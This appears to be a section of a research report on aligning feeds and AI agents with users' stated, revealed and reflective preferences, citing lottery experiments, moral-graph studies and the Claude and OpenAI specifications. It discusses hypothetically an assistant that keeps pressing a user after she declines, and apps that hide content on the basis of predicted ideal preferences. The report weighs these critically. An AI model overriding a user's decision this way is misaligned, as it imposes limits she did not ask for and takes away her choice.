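Some of the same researchers have tested feeds that follow people's values more directly. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users set a slider for each of the 19 values and reordered their feeds to match. When people had set one slider, they recognised the resulting feed 72.6 percent of the time. With several sliders, the figure fell to 61.5 percent, still better than chance. People can therefore see some of what their settings do, but checking the result gets harder as they set more sliders.

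The new order had almost no correlation with the engagement-based order (0.06 on average). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want. But a random order would also have almost no correlation with the engagement-based order, so the figure doesn't show that the new order is better.

Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on values could become "value echo chambers", although he guessed that many people care about seeing a range of views. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, the team has also considered algorithms that look for values people share across political divides.

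Kim and colleagues asked their 20 young adults to design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants favoured accuracy and diversity, balanced these against entertainment and relevance, and judged the result more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement. Designing for somebody else reduces the pressure to look good, but it also removes the temptation to click, and people may give an imaginary reader a worthier feed than they would put up with themselves.

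### Giving an agent choices or instructions

An agent that acts for Ruth could learn from what she has done or from what she tells it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two using lotteries. 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent received a person's 13 choices, and another received the person's instructions. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and tried to predict what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

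| Information given to the agent | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Choices outperformed instructions by less than half a lottery out of 13, but the difference is statistically clear. Two choices were enough to match the average performance of the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal inconsistencies. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546.

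The results varied widely between people. The agent given their choices did better for 46 percent of people, and the one given their instructions did better for 28 percent. When the researchers let people decide which agent should act for them, 56 percent of those for whom one agent was more accurate picked that agent, which isn't significantly better than guessing. The agent given choices had the greatest advantage for people whose choices often broke the standard theory's rules, perhaps because their preferences were more complicated to describe.

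#### Why matching later choices is the wrong score

Ellis and Huang's test is fair for an agent that should do whatever its user would have done, but if the agent is supposed to help the user choose better, the test penalises it for succeeding. Suppose Ruth watches clips on eight of ten nights and reads on the other two. She would stand by the clips on two of those eight nights, both after parents' evenings, and would rather have read on the other six.

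| Nights | What Ruth did | What she would ideally have done | Agent that copies her log | Agent that follows her instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ordinary nights | Clips | Novel | Clips | Novel |
| 2 ordinary nights | Novel | Novel | Clips | Novel |
| 2 nights after parents' evenings | Clips | Clips | Clips | Clips |

Over ten nights, the agent that copies her log matches her behaviour on eight and her ideal on two. The agent that follows her instructions matches her behaviour on four and her ideal on all ten. Scoring the agents by her later choices would therefore put the first one well ahead, even though it is the worse agent.

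The same thing can happen with lotteries. Some of Ellis and Huang's pairs tested dominance and independence, the rules that people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment often broke and sometimes wanted to follow after all. If someone tells an agent always to take the lottery with the higher average payment and then chooses differently themselves, the agent loses a point for following the instruction. The payments make the problem worse because people knew that the agent's choices might determine their bonus, so they had good reason to write instructions they wanted it to follow, even where these differed from their own habits. The score counted every such difference as a failure to communicate.

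Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because of temptation or a wish to look respectable. Their result is most useful where neither influence is likely, such as when someone tells an agent which flights to book.

A better test would show people both choices in the cases where theirs differed from the agent's, and ask which they stand by. It wouldn't reveal who made each choice, because people tend to defend whatever they believe they chose. The test could also include cases where the person and the agent agreed, pairing their shared choice with a made-up alternative, to show how often people change their minds for no particular reason. Because the test still relies on what people say, it would help to check the results against behavior that is harder to fake, such as whether they keep using the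 agent.

When agents were given both a person's choices and that person's instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent. If Ruth's designers give an agent her log and her rule without specifying which has priority, whether the agent follows the log or the rule may depend on which company's model they use.

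### Assistants and what users would approve of later

Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant to write comments on thirty of her pupils' essays, and that night she is delighted with the result. By the end of term she may still be glad, because she spent the time with her sister, or she may regret that she no longer knows how her pupils write. An assistant that learns only from her approval that night would treat both cases alike.

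Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, addresses this kind of case. It allows for people relying on Claude but attaches importance to whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This standard is based on what this report calls an ideal preference. The assistant still has to estimate what Ruth would endorse, usually from a single conversation, and the document doesn't settle which conditions of reflection count.

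Ruth may not be the only one instructing the assistant either. Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the businesses that build products on its models, and the people who use those products. A business that earns money from Ruth's attention could want something different from what she wants, so an assistant guided by what she would approve of on reflection also has to weigh other people's instructions.

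OpenAI puts more emphasis on what users ask for. Its Model Spec is a published set of rules for its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. They should do so even when some people would disagree with the result, because the company values human autonomy. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help people make their own best decisions by working to understand their goals and giving critical feedback when appropriate, without pushing an agenda.

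The two approaches could lead to the same behaviour with Ruth's essays. An assistant could write the comments and ask whether she would like a short summary of each pupil's progress. The offer would help if she wants to know her pupils' writing, and she could ignore it if she doesn't. The approaches would lead to different behaviour if she declined and the assistant still thought she would regret it. An instruction-following assistant would drop the matter, while one that tried to satisfy her reflective self would have some reason to keep pressing, and could easily become very annoying.

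Little direct evidence shows how often people's immediate approval of an assistant matches their later judgement. In the closest study, by Khambatta and colleagues, readers enjoyed one kind of article more but thought the other kind was a better use of their time. That study used news articles, and only a few minutes passed between the choice and the last rating. The difference could be larger or smaller for an assistant that people use at work for months.

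A direct test would ask the same people to rate the same answers at the end of a conversation and again some weeks later, when they know how the answers turned out. Researchers would need to compare the ratings answer by answer, because the overall approval rate can hide changes. If people approve of 80 answers out of 100 both times, they may have changed their minds about none of them or about as many as 40, with 20 moving in each direction. Researchers would also need to allow for noise in the ratings.

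### Acting for many people at once

Ruth's answer can decide how her own app behaves, but a company that trains one model for everybody has to combine answers from people who disagree. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose doing this with a moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in which situations. It works as follows:

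1. A chatbot asks people how an AI model should respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion. If someone replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what they pay attention to in choices of their own, or what somebody they admire would pay attention to.
2. It turns the reply into a "values card", a short list of the things the person attends to because they matter in themselves. One person's card might be about helping the girl find people with more life experience, and another's about helping her choose without anyone imposing an agenda.
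3. A language model writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Participants read three and say whether each person became wiser.
4. If most participants say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation.
5. PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages, finds the values that the arrows favour. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, then D also gets some credit from the first judgement.

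Here, one value is "wiser" than another in some situation if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first makes clear what was important about the second or balances it with something else. Asking which value is wiser is somewhat like asking an endorsement question, because people have to decide which of two grounds for choosing should govern the choice. It is closer to Watson's idea of valuing than to Frankfurt's second-order desires, because people compare reasons and don't have to say which of their desires they want to act on.

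Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and three deliberately contentious requests. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the arrows led back to where they started. Some 89 percent of participants said the process represented them well, and about as many thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

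The method also seemed to give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was what the researchers call "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, that value rose in the PageRank order, though it fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one value on one topic.

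#### Who decided what counts as wiser?

The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the stories may have persuaded participants to agree that the people in them had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result and that they don't yet know how much a convincing story sways people. Reversing the stories would be a good test. If most people in one group think a woman grows wiser when she stops reading to improve herself and learns to rest, and most people in another group think the same of the opposite change, the graph should include neither arrow.

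Participants also judged fictional people, and observers tend to see their own values in other people's true selves. Someone may agree that a character became wiser without wanting to make the same change. Asking each participant "Would you want to choose by this value yourself?" would tie the graph more closely to what participants themselves endorse.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which builds on this work, describes the graph as a way to find a group's wisest values without treating values as competing preferences in a vote. But some disagreements may have no wiser value that both sides accept. Klingefjord and colleagues leave these disagreements, about 4 percent of cases, out of the graph and suggest settling them another way, such as by voting or using separate models for different people. They also note that the best values for a human adviser may not be the best for an AI model.

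#### Would people accept the result of reflection?

Asking people whether they endorse a process is another way to handle disagreement. Someone who objects to an AI system's view of abortion might still accept it as the outcome of a fair debate, much as people accept election results they dislike.

In one survey, about 1,000 Americans judged seven ways of arriving at social policy, including democracy, long thought, and debate between well-intentioned experts. They then imagined a future society of intelligent, educated and well-meaning people using each method and reaching the opposite of their own view on abortion. On average, they still leaned toward agreeing with every method except asking friends and family.

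A second survey, also of about 1,000 Americans, asked how to choose the instructions for a very capable AI assistant, government adviser or robot. Letting the company decide was the least popular option. Following the users' values was popular for the assistant and the robot but unpopular for the government adviser. The most popular option was for the AI to think through many possible outcomes and choose what it believed would be best for society. Another option was for the AI to do what its users would do if they had a very long time to think, which is close to asking it to act on their ideal preferences. Options involving reflection were generally more popular than the rest.

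These answers commit people to nothing and concern situations that nobody has experienced. People tend to agree with survey statements, and hardly anyone opposes the best outcome for society. Most participants in the first survey also expected each method to arrive at something closer to their own view, and those who expected this most tended to like the method more. Control items such as "The AI should choose its values at random" would show how much of the approval comes from a general tendency to agree. A more demanding test would have people commit to a process while a real decision was still open, then ask those who lost whether they accepted the result.

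### The paternalism objection

An app that hides clips from Ruth at eleven stops an adult from doing something harmless that she wants to do. She may have said at lunchtime that she would rather read, but she is the same person at eleven, and by then she may know something she didn't know earlier. Whoever gives priority to the lunchtime answer is deciding which of her opinions counts. This is more worrying when a company makes that decision for millions of people, especially if its staff think novels are better than clips.

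One reply is that the app already influences what Ruth wants. It selects the next clip and controls whether it plays automatically, so not acting on her answer isn't neutral. Kanwal and Tran point out more generally that any design makes some actions easier and others harder. That is true, but some kinds of influence are still more objectionable than others. Turning off autoplay leaves Ruth free to watch whatever she likes with one more tap, while hiding the clips takes the option away. The reply is therefore a much better justification for changing a default than for removing a choice.

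Another is that people already accept some deliberate shaping of preferences. Kanwal and Tran mention moral education, public health campaigns against smoking, and informed consent rules that distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. But schools and health services usually answer to parents, patients or voters, while a video app has no comparable mandate. Ruth's fondness for clips is also not an illness.

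The best reply is that acting on someone's own instruction isn't paternalism in the ordinary sense. If Ruth asked for a lock at eleven, knowing she would resent it, the app is helping her do what she decided. It still needs to let her change her mind. Making her wait until the next day to cancel is fair only if she agreed to the delay when she set the lock, and she should be able to unlock it immediately in an emergency.

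This reply applies only to people who have given an instruction. A low ideal rating isn't a request, and a prediction that Ruth would give a low rating is even further from one. Brown's proposal for recommenders that people can control and understand would help, because users could correct a mistaken inference. But Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people often struggle to use such controls or to see how their actions affect a feed, and a setting that almost nobody finds doesn't make an intervention voluntary.

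What an app may do should therefore depend on where its authority comes from:

| What the app has to go on | What it could reasonably do |
|---|---|
| Ruth asked for a lock and can cancel it | Lock the clips at eleven |
| Ruth said she wants the novel to win, but gave no instruction | Turn off autoplay, tell her, and offer a lock |
| Similar users gave that answer, but Ruth has never answered | Ask her |
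| The designers think that reading would be good for her | Say so openly, if at all |

The objection also applies to ignoring people's answers. If Daniel asks an app to stop showing him men's dating profiles, a designer who refuses because they assume he is acting out of shame is overruling him too. The app can honour the request, keep it easy to reverse, and avoid praising him for it. Training a ranking model on his answer is different, because the model might learn that men in congregations like his tend to disown their attraction to men, and start hiding the same profiles from another man who never asked for that and was looking for a way out.
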